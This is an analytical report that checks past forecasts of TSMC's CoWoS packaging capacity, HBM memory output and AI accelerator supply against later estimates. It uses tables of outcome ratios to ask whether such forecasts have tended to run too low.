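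Micron's forecasts of the HBM market do not seem to have been driven mainly by a wish to advertise, which would have made them too high. Its December 2024 forecast for 2025 was too low, and its later ones were about right. Micron may have been restrained by its promise to raise its share of HBM to match its share of all DRAM. Investors could multiply the market forecast by that share to get a sales target for Micron, so an inflated forecast would have made the company more likely to disappoint them.

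Micron also met that promise at the early end of its schedule. In March 2025 it expected to reach the share by the last quarter of the year, and by September it expected to do so in the third quarter. In June 2026 it said it was keeping the two shares in line to balance supply across its customers. Its HBM output therefore depends partly on how much ordinary DRAM it chooses to make, and it may not convert every wafer it can to HBM, even if the HBM market grows.

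## SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI on how many accelerators could be made

Forecasts of packaging and memory are useful mainly for estimating how many accelerators the industry can build. SemiAnalysis estimated this for Nvidia's H100 in July 2023, and Epoch AI did so for AI chips in general in August 2024. Nvidia passed SemiAnalysis' estimate within about six to nine months and later exceeded it by half. Epoch AI's estimate is for 2030, so only parts of it can be checked, but CoWoS capacity has so far grown faster than it assumed.

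### SemiAnalysis in July 2023

On 5 July 2023, Patel and colleagues wrote that the H100 would stay sold out until the first quarter of 2024 and that Nvidia would ramp up to more than 400,000 H100s per quarter. Three weeks later, SemiAnalysis forecast that a shortage of CoWoS capacity would keep GPUs scarce through the second quarter of 2024.

Nvidia does not report how many accelerators it sells each quarter. Epoch AI estimates the number by splitting Nvidia's revenue from AI hardware among its products and dividing by estimated prices. The figures below come from a quarterly table that Epoch AI produced in January 2026. They combine the H100 with the H200, a version with more memory that Nvidia introduced in 2024.

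| Quarter | H100s and H200s sold | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2023 | 151,000 | 128,000–179,000 |
| July–September 2023 | 260,000 | 219,000–307,000 |
| October–December 2023 | 422,000 | 356,000–501,000 |
| January–March 2024 | 551,000 | 467,000–647,000 |
| April–June 2024 | 649,000 | 552,000–762,000 |
| July–September 2024 | 791,000 | 676,000–930,000 |
| October–December 2024 | 681,000 | 580,000–797,000 |

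SemiAnalysis gave no date for its figure of 400,000, so the score depends on the quarter chosen. The outcome ratio is 1.06 for the last quarter of 2023 and 1.38 for the first quarter of 2024. According to Epoch AI, H200s made up about 5% of sales in the second quarter of 2024 and 25% in the third. Excluding H200s, H100 sales peaked at about 616,000 a quarter, a ratio of 1.54. "More than 400,000" was therefore correct as a minimum, but much too low as an estimate of the level at which production would settle.

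It is less certain that Nvidia's quarterly sales reached 400,000 before the end of 2023. Epoch AI assumes an average H100 price of about $30,700 that year. SemiAnalysis had estimated about $24,000 in May 2023, and at that price Nvidia would have sold about 540,000 in the last quarter. But Huang said in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China, fewer than the 4.3 million in Epoch AI's model. Reducing every quarter in the model proportionally gives 393,000 for the last quarter of 2023 and 512,000 for the next. On any of these assumptions, quarterly sales had passed 400,000 by early 2024.

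The two dates are harder to score because nobody outside Nvidia can see its order book, but prices give a hint. In September 2024 the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia sold H100s for $20,000–23,000 after a recent price cut. Companies seldom cut the price of a product in short supply, so the H100 shortage had probably ended by then, within about a quarter of SemiAnalysis' date.

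CoWoS stayed scarce for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest chip designers were still using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025. Read as a forecast about accelerators in general, the date was therefore at least nine months too early. TSMC's own dates for the end of the shortage were also too early.

### What SemiAnalysis sold and what it gave away

These three statements are a small part of what SemiAnalysis forecast that month. The article of 5 July offered subscribers quarterly supply estimates for fourteen companies, including Nvidia, Google and the three HBM makers. If those estimates covered only the next four quarters, subscribers got 56 numbers, while the free text has one. The free article also includes a chart of CoWoS customers, but it is marked "not to scale or percentage". The second article also reserved its findings on 28 suppliers for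 subscribers.

The later public record is also thin. In 2025 SemiAnalysis wrote that it had told clients in early August about "massive upward revisions" to orders for Google's TPUs in 2026. In September it told them that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs, which Anthropic and Google confirmed in October. SemiAnalysis published the free article describing these forecasts after the confirmation.

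The predicted direction was right, at least in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. The January table lists 781,000 TPUs for the same quarter of 2025, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. Google's supply of computing power had grown 2.5-fold with almost no increase in the number of chips. SemiAnalysis published no order figure in the free text, so there is no ratio to compute.

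The TPU example is evidence that SemiAnalysis sometimes learns of changes in the supply chain months before the public. It doesn't show how often the firm is wrong, and a firm that sells forecasts has more reason to publicise its successes than its failures. Only a subscriber who kept the old spreadsheets could calculate the error rate.

One of SemiAnalysis's forecasts became public through Epoch AI, but it is about electricity. SemiAnalysis expected computing equipment in North American data centres to grow from about 36 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 48 at the end of 2024. AI accounted for only 3 of the original 36 gigawatts. The forecast is of little use for counting accelerators, because the total could have been just as accurate if AI capacity had barely changed or if it had doubled, which would have taken only a quarter of the growth.

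### How Epoch AI reached 100 million

In August 2024 Epoch AI published a report on whether AI developers could keep quadrupling the computation used to train their largest models every year until 2030. One chapter estimated how many chips they could get, counted in H100-equivalents, a unit that adjusts for each chip's performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines the unit by the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

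The estimate combined several assumptions:

1. TSMC's CoWoS capacity would rise from 14,000–15,000 wpm in December 2023 to 33,000–35,000 at the end of 2024.
2. Production of GPU dies would grow by 30–100% a year to 2030.
3. The industry would produce 10–37 million leading-edge processor wafers by 2030, and data-centre GPUs would get about 20% of them.
4. One AI developer would own 10–40% of the world's data-centre GPUs and use about 80% of its share for training.
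5. A training run would last two to nine months.

Epoch AI's median result was 100 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. The median would support a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 100 million running at full speed for 4.2 months (the geometric mean of two and nine months) would perform about 2.2 × 10³⁰. Epoch AI's figure is about 40% of that, which is reasonable because chips spend much of a training run waiting for data.

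The 100 million is the number of H100-equivalents available to one developer for one training run. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's assumptions, a developer owns 20% of the world's chips and trains with 80% of those, or 16% of the total. The world would therefore need about 625 million H100-equivalents in total.

The figure is easy to misread because the report uses "100 million" in two senses. Epoch AI calculated that a training run on the existing trend would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If one developer could get a fifth of all production, the world would need to make about 100 million to stay on trend. The other 100 million is the number that one developer could probably use, and quoting it as a world total understates Epoch AI's forecast by a factor of about six.

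### The starting point and the growth range

Epoch AI's figures for CoWoS capacity match the ones the Taiwanese news agency CNA published early in 2024, which were out of date by August. In April, TrendForce had forecast nearly 40,000 wpm for the end of the year, and capacity reached 35,000–40,000. The midpoints of Epoch AI's forecast and the actual range differ by a factor of 1.10, which is a small error, but large for a forecast made only four months ahead.

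The growth range of 30–100% a year is more important, because it compounds. Epoch AI based it on recent CoWoS expansions and companies' expectations. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow by 50% a year, which Epoch AI converted into about 35% more GPUs a year after allowing for price rises. It converted AMD's expectation of 70% growth into about 60%. TSMC's target for CoWoS growth and SK Hynix's forecast for HBM growth were both 60% a year, near the middle of the range.

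Most of these expectations turned out to be too low in the short run, so comparing them was a weaker check than it seemed. Epoch AI also cited an analyst firm that expected HBM production to grow by 45% a year from 2023 to 2028, reaching 6.4 times its 2023 volume. If demand at least tripled in 2024, as TechInsights estimated, and grew by another 75–130% in 2025, it reached at least 5.3 times its 2023 level in two years. The market may have reached the analyst firm's 2028 level almost three years early, though this comparison mixes demand with production.

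The range was also too low for 2024, the year Epoch AI published it. An increase from 14,000–15,000 wpm to 33,000–35,000 wpm is growth of 120–150%, well above the range's upper end of 100%. Epoch AI had apparently not included 2024 among the "recent" expansions.

The next table compares the range with later estimates of TSMC's capacity. It starts from Epoch AI's own figure for December 2023.

| Period | Growth in CoWoS capacity per year, from midpoints | Using the ends of the ranges |
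|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 159% | 133–186% |
| 2025 | 87% | 63–114% |
| 2024 and 2025 together | 120% | 108–131% |
| 2026, if it ends at 120,000–140,000 wpm | 86% | 60–115% |

Growth over 2024 and 2025 combined was above Epoch AI's range even in the slowest case, but all of the excess came from 2024. In 2025, the first full year after the report, growth was probably within the range and close to the top. It would have been above 100% if capacity reached 80,000 wpm at the end of that year, which some industry estimates support. Current projections also put 2026 growth near the top of the range.

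Epoch AI's low starting point adds slightly to the error. Growth of 30–100% from 34,000 wafers per month gives 44,000–68,000 at the end of 2025, and TSMC reached about 70,000. The geometric mean of that range is about 55,000, which makes the ratio of actual to forecast capacity 1.28. Epoch AI did not publish that middle figure, so this ratio should be given less weight than a ratio based on an explicit forecast.

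### Why fast early growth does not refute a forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's range describes average annual growth over about six years. Growth of 30% a year would raise capacity from 34,000 wpm at the end of 2024 to 164,000 wpm at the end of 2030, and growth of 100% a year would raise it to about 2.2 million wpm. The high figure is more than 13 times the low one because the difference in growth rates compounds each year.

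To exceed 2.2 million wpm, TSMC would have to grow 99% a year for five years from its 2025 level. Growth normally gets harder as the base gets larger. Doubling capacity in 2024 meant adding about 15,000 wpm, while doubling it from 130,000 wpm would mean adding another 130,000. A few more years of 60% growth would bring the average back into the middle of the range.

The bottom of the range already looks unlikely. If TSMC ends this year at 130,000 wpm, it needs to grow only 6% a year to pass 164,000 by 2030, and most forecasts for the end of 2027 are above that figure. The evidence since 2024 has not contradicted the upper part of the range.

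Faster CoWoS growth also does not guarantee more accelerators if memory is the tighter constraint, as it was by the second half of 2025.

### From wafers to accelerators and computing power

Accelerator output grows more slowly than wafer output because packages keep getting larger. Epoch AI assumes that a memory stack measures 11 by 11 millimetres, so the H100's processor die and six places for memory cover about 1,540 square millimetres of the interposer. Blackwell has two processor dies and eight memory stacks. If each die is as large as the H100's, the dies and stacks together cover about 2,600 square millimetres, 1.69 times as much.

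A CoWoS wafer therefore holds only about 59% as many Blackwell packages as H100 packages, ignoring the gaps between chips and the waste at the wafer's edge. If Nvidia switched completely from H100 to Blackwell while doubling its CoWoS wafers, it would get only about 19% more accelerators, but 2.4 times as many processor dies, because each Blackwell package holds two.

Nvidia made part of that switch in 2025. The table compares its estimated CoWoS use with its estimated sales. The sales estimates cover only January to September because the January table is incomplete for the end of 2025.

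| Measure for Nvidia | 2024 | 2025 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers used, full year | 187,000 | 377,000 | 2.0 |
| Accelerators sold, January–September | 2.63 million | 3.28 million | 1.25 |
| Processor dies in those accelerators | 2.63 million | 5.34 million | 2.0 |
| Computing power of those accelerators, in H100-equivalents | 2.09 million | 5.97 million | 2.9 |

Part of the gap between wafer growth and accelerator growth comes from chips that Nvidia made but did not sell. During those nine months of 2025, it finished roughly 1.2 million H20s and H200s that it later wrote off or still held at the end of the year. Including them raises the growth factor for accelerators to about 1.7. Epoch AI may also have counted too few Blackwells. Its model gives 2.54 million through October 2025, while Huang's statement implies 3 million. With both corrections, the factor is about 1.8,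 which is still below the factor for wafers but much closer to it than the factor based on sales alone.

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of 30–100% growth was for GPU dies, and it expected the number of dies "of a fixed size" to grow roughly in line with packaging. Growth in CoWoS wafers is a fair guide to growth in dies. It overstates growth in accelerators, and understates growth in computing power because newer dies are more powerful.

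The worldwide figures fit this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that companies installed 2.7 times as much new AI computing power in 2025 as in 2024. TSMC's total CoWoS capacity for 2025 was 1.8 to 2.1 times its 2024 total. If nearly all the new accelerators used CoWoS and TSMC's lines were about equally busy in both years, each wafer carried 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before.

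Mixing up products can also distort a forecast's score. Epoch AI's 2024 report cited an expectation that Nvidia would ship 1.5–2 million H100s that year. The January table lists 2.67 million H100s and H200s combined, or 1.3 to 1.8 times the expected number. H100s alone accounted for about 1.76 million in the first three quarters. If they made up less than half of fourth-quarter sales, the year's H100 total was 1.8–2.1 million, and the expectation was about right.

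The 2024 report cited 3.76 million Nvidia data-centre GPUs for 2023, nearly three times the 1.29 million in the January table. The table covers only Nvidia's main AI accelerators and their Chinese versions, while the higher figure evidently includes many less powerful chips. A forecast that applied the H100's growth rates to the 3.76 million would have been badly wrong.

### Epoch AI's newest estimates

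In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October it gave a lower estimate for the period since 2024, a factor of about 2.5 a year, or a doubling every nine months. The difference comes largely from 2023, when the first wave of H100s raised quarterly sales about sixfold. After one year, sales would be about a third higher at the January rate than at the October rate.

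An older Epoch AI estimate, by contrast, would have given too low a figure for 2025. Epoch had found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown by a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019, but the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, about 1.3 times what that rate would have produced. Neither trend was published as a forecast, but people often use such trends as forecasts, and here the result was too high or too low depending on the starting year.

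Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant. Nvidia's sales did not yet include any of its new Rubin accelerators by the end of July 2026, and a pause between generations can look like a lasting slowdown. By contrast, the total computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled within a single quarter, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) say in *The Epoch Brief* that this helped support the overall trend.

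These newer figures allow a rough check of the 2030 forecast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that AI chips sold up to about the end of 2025 totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The table divides each of Epoch AI's 2024 figures for one training run by 16% to get a world total. It then calculates the growth needed to reach that total from 15 million over five years.

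| H100-equivalents for one training run in 2030 | Implied world total | Growth factor needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million (low end) | 125 million | 1.5 |
| 100 million (median) | 625 million | 2.1 |
| 400 million (high end) | 2.5 billion | 2.8 |

Recent growth is above Epoch AI's median path. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing power grew by a factor of 2.6 over the latest year. If it grew by a factor of 2.5 each year through 2030, the world would have nearly 1.5 billion H100-equivalents, and one developer could train with about 234 million, more than twice Epoch AI's median but well inside its range. Slightly slower growth, by a factor of 2.1 a year, would make the median almost exactly right.

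The low and high rows are less reliable than the middle one because Epoch AI's range also allows for one developer owning a larger or smaller share of all chips. A developer could therefore reach either end of the range with a different world total from the one shown. For example, a developer with 40% of the world's chips could use 400 million for training if the total were 1.25 billion.

Epoch AI also revises its sales estimates as evidence arrives. Most of the 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, and in March it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Based on the quarterly table, the first change added roughly 0.8 million H100-equivalents and the second removed about 0.7 million. The world total hardly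 moved because the two changes nearly cancelled out, but the figures for two of the four largest designers changed a great deal. A forecast for Google or Amazon is therefore much harder to score than one for the whole industry.

H100-equivalents also leave out some of what memory adds. Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year that computing power grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's index for this kind of work includes memory and the connections between chips as well as operations per second. A forecast in H100-equivalents could be accurate for training but greatly underestimate how many agents the same chips can run.

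Epoch AI's overall conclusion may hold even if its chip forecast proves too low, because in its 2024 report it expected electricity to limit training before chips did. It estimated that the largest training run likely to be possible by 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Its median forecast of chip supply would have allowed a run more than four times as large.

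## Which way the errors leaned, and why

Forecasters have underestimated CoWoS and HBM capacity more often than they have overestimated it, but mostly in 2023. Of 40 forecasts whose dates have passed, 22 were too low, 14 were too high and 4 matched the later figure. All 13 made in 2023 were too low. Of the 27 made since then, 9 were too low and 14 were too high.

### Forty forecasts and their outcomes

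The table below includes suppliers' own guidance and targets. It uses the midpoint of each range and treats "over 30,000" as 30,000. For yearly totals, the forecast horizon runs to December. The table leaves out repeated figures, undated forecasts and projections that were probably the source of the end-2025 outcome figure. It also leaves out stray mid-2024 estimates from TweakTown and LongPort, which missed in opposite directions.

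In October 2023, TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging in High Demand, TSMC and OAST Increasing Equipment Orders* reported industry estimates of 12,000–14,000 wafers per month (wpm) for 2023 and over 30,000 for 2024. Wccftech's *TSMC’s AI Chip Capacity Growth Ahead Of Schedule Says Morgan Stanley* reported that the bank expected 80,000 wpm by 2025, a year earlier than first planned. In late 2024, Wccftech also reported a forecast of 90,000 wpm for the end of 2025.

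Micron's *MU Q4 2024 Earnings Call* forecast an HBM market of over $25 billion in 2025. Samsung's early targets appear in SemiMedia's *Insider* (2024).

| Quantity | Made | Source | Months ahead | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS, end of 2023 (wpm) | June 2023 | DIGITIMES, via Tom's Hardware | 6 | 11,000 | 14,500 | 1.32 |
| | June 2023 | TrendForce | 6 | 12,000 | 14,500 | 1.21 |
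| | October 2023 | Industry, via TrendForce | 2 | 13,000 | 14,500 | 1.12 |
| CoWoS, end of 2024 (wpm) | June 2023 | DIGITIMES, via Tom's Hardware | 18 | 20,000 | 37,500 | 1.88 |
| | June 2023 | DIGITIMES, via Tom's Hardware | 18 | 15,550 | 37,500 | 2.41 |
| | June 2023 | TrendForce | 18 | 16,200 | 37,500 | 2.31 |
| | July 2023 | TSMC | 17 | 29,000 | 37,500 | 1.29 |
| | August 2023 | JPMorgan, via TrendForce | 16 | 29,000 | 37,500 | 1.29 |
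| | October 2023 | Industry, via TrendForce | 14 | 30,000 | 37,500 | 1.25 |
| | November 2023 | UDN News, via TrendForce | 13 | 35,000 | 37,500 | 1.07 |
| | January 2024 | DIGITIMES | 11 | 32,000 | 37,500 | 1.17 |
| | Early 2024 | CNA | 11 | 34,000 | 37,500 | 1.10 |
| | March 2024 | MoneyDJ, via TrendForce | 9 | 40,000 | 37,500 | 0.94 |
| | April 2024 | TrendForce | 8 | 40,000 | 37,500 | 0.94 |
| CoWoS, end of 2025 (wpm) | July 2024 | TSMC | 17 | 75,000 | 70,000 | 0.93 |
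| | August 2024 | Industry, via Chen and Shen | 16 | 60,000 | 70,000 | 1.17 |
| | August 2024 | DIGITIMES | 16 | 65,000 | 70,000 | 1.08 |
| | October 2024 | MoneyDJ, via TrendForce | 14 | 80,000 | 70,000 | 0.88 |
| | 2024 | Morgan Stanley, via Wccftech | 12 or more | 80,000 | 70,000 | 0.88 |
| | November 2024 | Citi, via SemiMedia | 13 | 95,000 | 70,000 | 0.74 |
| | November 2024 | Industry, via Chen and Chen | 13 | 75,000 | 70,000 | 0.93 |
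| | Late 2024 | Industry, via Wccftech | 12 or more | 90,000 | 70,000 | 0.78 |
| | January 2025 | TrendForce, via SemiMedia | 11 | 77,500 | 70,000 | 0.90 |
| | March 2025 | Kuo | 9 | 70,000 | 70,000 | 1.00 |
| HBM wafers, end of 2024 (wpm) | March 2024 | Wu, for Samsung | 9 | 130,000 | 120,000 | 0.92 |
| | March 2024 | TrendForce, for SK Hynix | 9 | 122,500 | 120,000 | 0.98 |
| | March 2024 | TrendForce, for Micron | 9 | 20,000 | 25,000 | 1.25 |
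| | Spring 2024 | Samsung's target, via SemiMedia | About 8 | 145,000 | 120,000 | 0.83 |
| HBM wafers, end of 2025 (wpm) | Spring 2024 | Samsung's target, via SemiMedia | About 20 | 200,000 | 170,000 | 0.85 |
| | July 2024 | Commercial Times, via TrendForce, for all three makers | 17 | 540,000 | 375,000 | 0.69 |
| | September 2024 | TrendForce, for Samsung | 15 | 170,000 | 170,000 | 1.00 |
| | September 2024 | TrendForce, for SK Hynix | 15 | 153,000 | 160,000 | 1.05 |
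| HBM bit demand, growth factor in 2024 | June 2023 | TrendForce | 18 | 1.3 | At least 3 | 2.3 |
| | August 2023 | TrendForce | 16 | 2.0 | At least 3 | 1.5 |
| | May 2024 | TrendForce | 7 | 3 | At least 3 | 1.00 |
| HBM bit demand, growth factor in 2025 | May 2024 | TrendForce | 19 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| HBM market in 2024 | August 2023 | TrendForce | 16 | $8.9 billion | $18 billion | 2.02 |
| HBM market in 2025 | September 2024 | Micron | 15 | $25 billion | $35 billion | 1.40 |
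| | December 2024 | Micron | 12 | $30 billion | $35 billion | 1.17 |
| | March 2025 | Micron | 9 | $35 billion | $35 billion | 1.00 |

The next table counts the forecasts on each side of 1.

| Group | Too low (ratio above 1) | Matched | Too high (ratio below 1) | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS, all | 14 | 1 | 9 | 1.09 |
| CoWoS, under a year ahead | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1.10 |
| CoWoS, a year or more ahead | 9 | 0 | 6 | 1.08 |
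| HBM, all | 8 | 3 | 5 | 1.02 |
| HBM, under a year ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.99 |
| HBM, a year or more ahead | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1.16 |

The HBM median of 1.02 is misleading because it combines two opposite errors. The eight forecasts in wafers have a median ratio of 0.95, and five of them were too high. The eight in bits or dollars have a median of 1.28, and six were too low and none too high. Forecasters slightly overestimated how much capacity the memory makers would install and greatly underestimated how much memory customers would want.

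### The case that forecasts run low

Most of the large errors were underestimates. Twelve forecasts were too low by a factor of at least 1.25, and three were too high by at least that factor. The worst underestimate was off by a factor of 2.4, and the worst overestimate by a factor of 1.4.

In 2023, forecasters with very different information all underestimated CoWoS capacity for the end of 2024. They included TSMC, which was buying the machines, as well as TrendForce, DIGITIMES and JPMorgan.

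One would also expect this pattern in a growing market. Packagers rarely scrap machines during a shortage, so existing capacity is close to a minimum for future capacity, and orders already placed raise that minimum. There is no similar limit on how many more machines TSMC may order. A forecast that counts only machines installed or on order will therefore be too low whenever TSMC orders more in time for them to be running by the forecast date.

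Most 2025 forecasts of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026 will prove too low if capacity reaches the 120,000–140,000 wpm that analysts now project. Demand surprised TSMC again this year. TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026) reports that co-chief operating officer Cliff Hou said the company's need for equipment had grown by 90% between the end of 2025 and July, and that he had not seen demand grow so fast in 30 years. The figure covers equipment in general, so the need for CoWoS equipment may have grown faster or slower.

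### The case against a general lean

Ten of the twelve large underestimates date from June to October 2023. All ten missed the sudden rise in demand for AI accelerators and TSMC's response to it. Without the three June 2023 forecasts for the end of 2024, the geometric mean of the CoWoS ratios falls from 1.13 to 1.03.

Forecasters then raised their estimates, perhaps too far. Seven of the ten CoWoS forecasts for the end of 2025 were too high if capacity was 70,000 wpm. In the spring of 2024, TrendForce already thought that capacity might nearly double in 2025, to just under 80,000 wpm, which would probably have been more growth than TSMC achieved. A year earlier, TrendForce had expected growth of 30–40%.

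The direction of the CoWoS errors is harder to judge because the 2025 outcome is uncertain. If capacity reached 80,000 wpm, the number of forecasts that were too low rises from 14 to 18, and the number that were too high falls from 9 to 4. The median changes much less, from 1.09 to 1.13. If capacity was 65,000 wpm, the median would be 1.08.

Even if all the forecasts were independent, 22 underestimates and 14 overestimates would be weak evidence of a tendency to underestimate. If each miss were equally likely to be too low or too high, at least 22 of 36 would be too low about 12% of the time.

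But the forecasts are far from independent. Several draw on MoneyDJ's supply chain sources, and JPMorgan may have started from TSMC's guidance. A forecast of 75,000 wpm for 2025 appeared in DIGITIMES in November 2024, in the Economic Daily News in January (which TrendForce relayed) and in SemiMedia in February. The table states that figure only once, but TSMC's guidance implies it too, and TrendForce's range starts at 75,000.

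Statisticians have a simple formula for the effect of shared errors. If *n* forecasts have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, they tell us as much about the average error as this many independent forecasts:

*n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

Forty forecasts are equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones if the correlation between their errors is 0.2, and to about 2 if it is 0.5. The true correlation is unknown, but forecasters who talk to the same equipment makers about the same customer probably share a large part of their errors.

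Counting separate surprises gives a similar number. The first was the 2023 surge, which covers every forecast for the end of 2023 and most for 2024. The second was the 2025 expansion. CoWoS forecasts for that year were about right or somewhat high, and HBM wafer forecasts ranged from much too high to slightly too low. Two of the three HBM dollar forecasts were too low, and the other matched. Samsung's long wait for Nvidia's approval is arguably a third surprise, because its causes were technical.

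There are only two or three independent episodes, and forecasts clearly underestimated supply only in the first. Even if all three errors had gone the same way, there would be a one-in-four chance of that happening by luck. The 2026 surge will add another episode, probably another underestimate, once the December figures are known.

### Announced plans and equipment orders

Forecasters often start from a producer's current plan. In 2023 and early 2024, estimates of CoWoS capacity for the end of 2024 followed TSMC's orders for machines closely:

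| New orders from TSMC | Estimates for the end of 2024 that followed |
|---|---|
| April and June 2023 | 14,500–20,000 wpm in June |
| October 2023 | Over 30,000 wpm in October, 35,000 in November |
| March 2024 | Over 40,000 wpm in March |

JPMorgan's August 2023 figure came between two waves of orders, but after TSMC had announced that it would double capacity.

People inside the supply chain made the same mistake. TrendForce reported that an executive at a Taiwanese equipment company had believed TSMC was finished ordering CoWoS machines, and was surprised by the new wave of orders in October 2023. Some of the suppliers' orders were public by then. Scientech had more than 30 orders for wet-etching equipment, and two other suppliers reportedly had more than 40 orders from TSMC's Longtan plant. Those orders showed that TSMC was expanding, but not whether it would order more.

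A forecast based on a producer's plan will be too low only if the producer later raises the plan. Samsung instead lowered its HBM target for the end of 2025 and cut its planned bit output for that year by 11–14%, so forecasts based on the earlier target were too high.

Equipment lead times determine how much a plan can still change. In October 2023, suppliers expected to deliver TSMC's latest orders in March or April, about six months later. Machines ordered in March 2024 were due in the fourth quarter, seven to nine months later. In July 2026, Chen reported lead times of at least seven to nine months, and in October, Tom's Hardware reported eight months.

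If delivery takes eight months, TSMC has to order a machine by the end of April to receive it by December, and earlier to have it running by then. TSMC therefore has about ten months to change the outcome after a forecast made in June for December of the following year. The errors fit this explanation. The median error, in either direction, was a factor of 1.11 for CoWoS forecasts made less than a year ahead and 1.25 for those with longer horizons.

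The ten-month lead times explain the size of the errors better than their direction, because TSMC can postpone orders as well as add them during that time. Lead times also don't strictly limit capacity. Capacity in December 2023 was 1.2 to 1.3 times what forecasts made that June had predicted, partly because TSMC modified machines it already had.

The 2023 error should now be harder to repeat within a single year. Packaging tools took three to six months to arrive in mid-2023 and now take about eight. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) found in April that the CoWoS shortage had spread to production equipment, substrates and packaging materials. New orders from TSMC will therefore take longer to become capacity, even if demand again exceeds expectations.

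### Overbooking and cautious suppliers

If customers overbook, forecasts based on their bookings will be too high. This may have happened in late 2024, when Citi, Morgan Stanley, MoneyDJ and Wccftech all gave forecasts of 80,000 wpm or more for the end of 2025. In March 2025, TrendForce attributed TSMC's adjustment of its capacity to earlier overbooking. But none of the four gave a method for its forecast, so there is no direct evidence that bookings inflated the figures.

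Forecasters who fear overbooking can discount orders too heavily and forecast too little demand. This may explain why TrendForce's August 2023 forecast of the HBM market was so low. Analysts who discounted orders heavily in 2023 were wrong because most of the demand was real.

Cautious guidance explains some underestimates, but TSMC's guidance was not always too low. Its guidance to double capacity in 2024, reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Boosts CoWoS Production 20% to Meet Surging Demand*, was too low, but its guidance for 2025 was probably slightly too high.

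Micron looks more consistently cautious. Its forecast for the 2025 HBM market rose in six months from over $25 billion to over $30 billion and then over $35 billion. Each figure was defensible as a minimum, but the first was too low to use as a central estimate. Samsung's targets for 2024 and 2025 were both too high by about a fifth. A company behind its rivals has reasons to announce an ambitious plan, including to win customers.

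The direction of an error may depend little on general optimism about AI, as two forecasts made five days apart suggest. On 25 September 2024, Micron expected HBM to make up around 6% of all DRAM bits in 2025. On 30 September, TrendForce forecast 10%. DRAMeXchange later estimated that the share was about 8% at the end of 2025. Since the share was rising, Micron's 6% may have been close for the year as a whole, but TrendForce's 10% was too high.

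### Why HBM errors differ from CoWoS errors

CoWoS capacity depends mostly on TSMC's decisions. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported yields above 98%, so a perfect process would add only about 2% to output. The main uncertainty is therefore how many machines TSMC will buy.

Even when HBM makers install the expected machines, yield can make forecasts of their output far too high or too low. In 2024 TrendForce put HBM yields at only 50–60%, as TechPowerUp reported. Raising yields from 55% to 80% would increase output by 45% from the same number of wafers, while a failed redesign could cancel a year's expansion.

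The industry once expected Micron to have capacity for about 40,000 wpm at the end of 2024, 1.6 times the later figure. Asia Business Daily's *Lack of Essential TSV Process Experience for 5th Gen HBM Production* attributed Micron's lower capacity mainly to its lack of experience with the TSV process. The table omits the older expectation because its date is unknown.

Customer approval led to an even larger error. A 2023 TrendForce forecast, reported by TechPowerUp, predicted that Samsung and SK Hynix would have similar shares of the HBM market in 2023 or 2024, with a combined share of about 95%, and that Micron's share might shrink slightly. By the second quarter of 2025, SK Hynix had 62%, Micron 21% and Samsung 17%, according to Counterpoint figures in Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics' HBM Sales to Rise 2.5 Times Next Year*.

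At the end of that year, Samsung had about as much capacity as SK Hynix and nearly four times as much as Micron. Micron therefore had four to five times as much market share per wafer of reported capacity as Samsung. The comparison is rough because it combines spring market shares with winter capacity, but no plausible correction would remove a gap that large.

New plants are the slowest way to add HBM supply. Micron started building an HBM packaging plant in Singapore in January 2025, expected it to add meaningful capacity from 2027, and planned to meet demand from its existing sites until then. Makers can therefore increase HBM output within a year or so of a surge in demand only by converting ordinary DRAM lines, improving yields or finishing plants early. SK Hynix planned to start its M15X plant four months early, in February 2026, but with only about 10,000 wafers per month at first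 (TrendForce), about 6% of its HBM capacity at the time.

These limits make forecasts less likely to underestimate HBM wafers than CoWoS wafers, and the settled forecasts are consistent with this. A forecast in dollars can still be too low if prices rise, even if memory output is no higher than expected.

### Demand or supply

Most of the large errors came from misjudging demand. TSMC ordered more machines after customers asked for more chips, so a forecaster who underestimated demand in 2023 also underestimated the capacity that followed. Samsung's HBM, which lacked customer approval, is the main exception.

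Estimates of the shortage suggest that forecasters misjudged demand by more than supply. In August 2023, JPMorgan estimated a shortage of 20–30%, with CoWoS as a main bottleneck, according to TrendForce. If supply covered 70–80% of demand, 25–43% more capacity would have closed the gap. By the end of 2024, TSMC had nearly quadrupled its capacity from about 10,000 wafers per month in August 2023, and the four largest chip designers were still using almost all of it.

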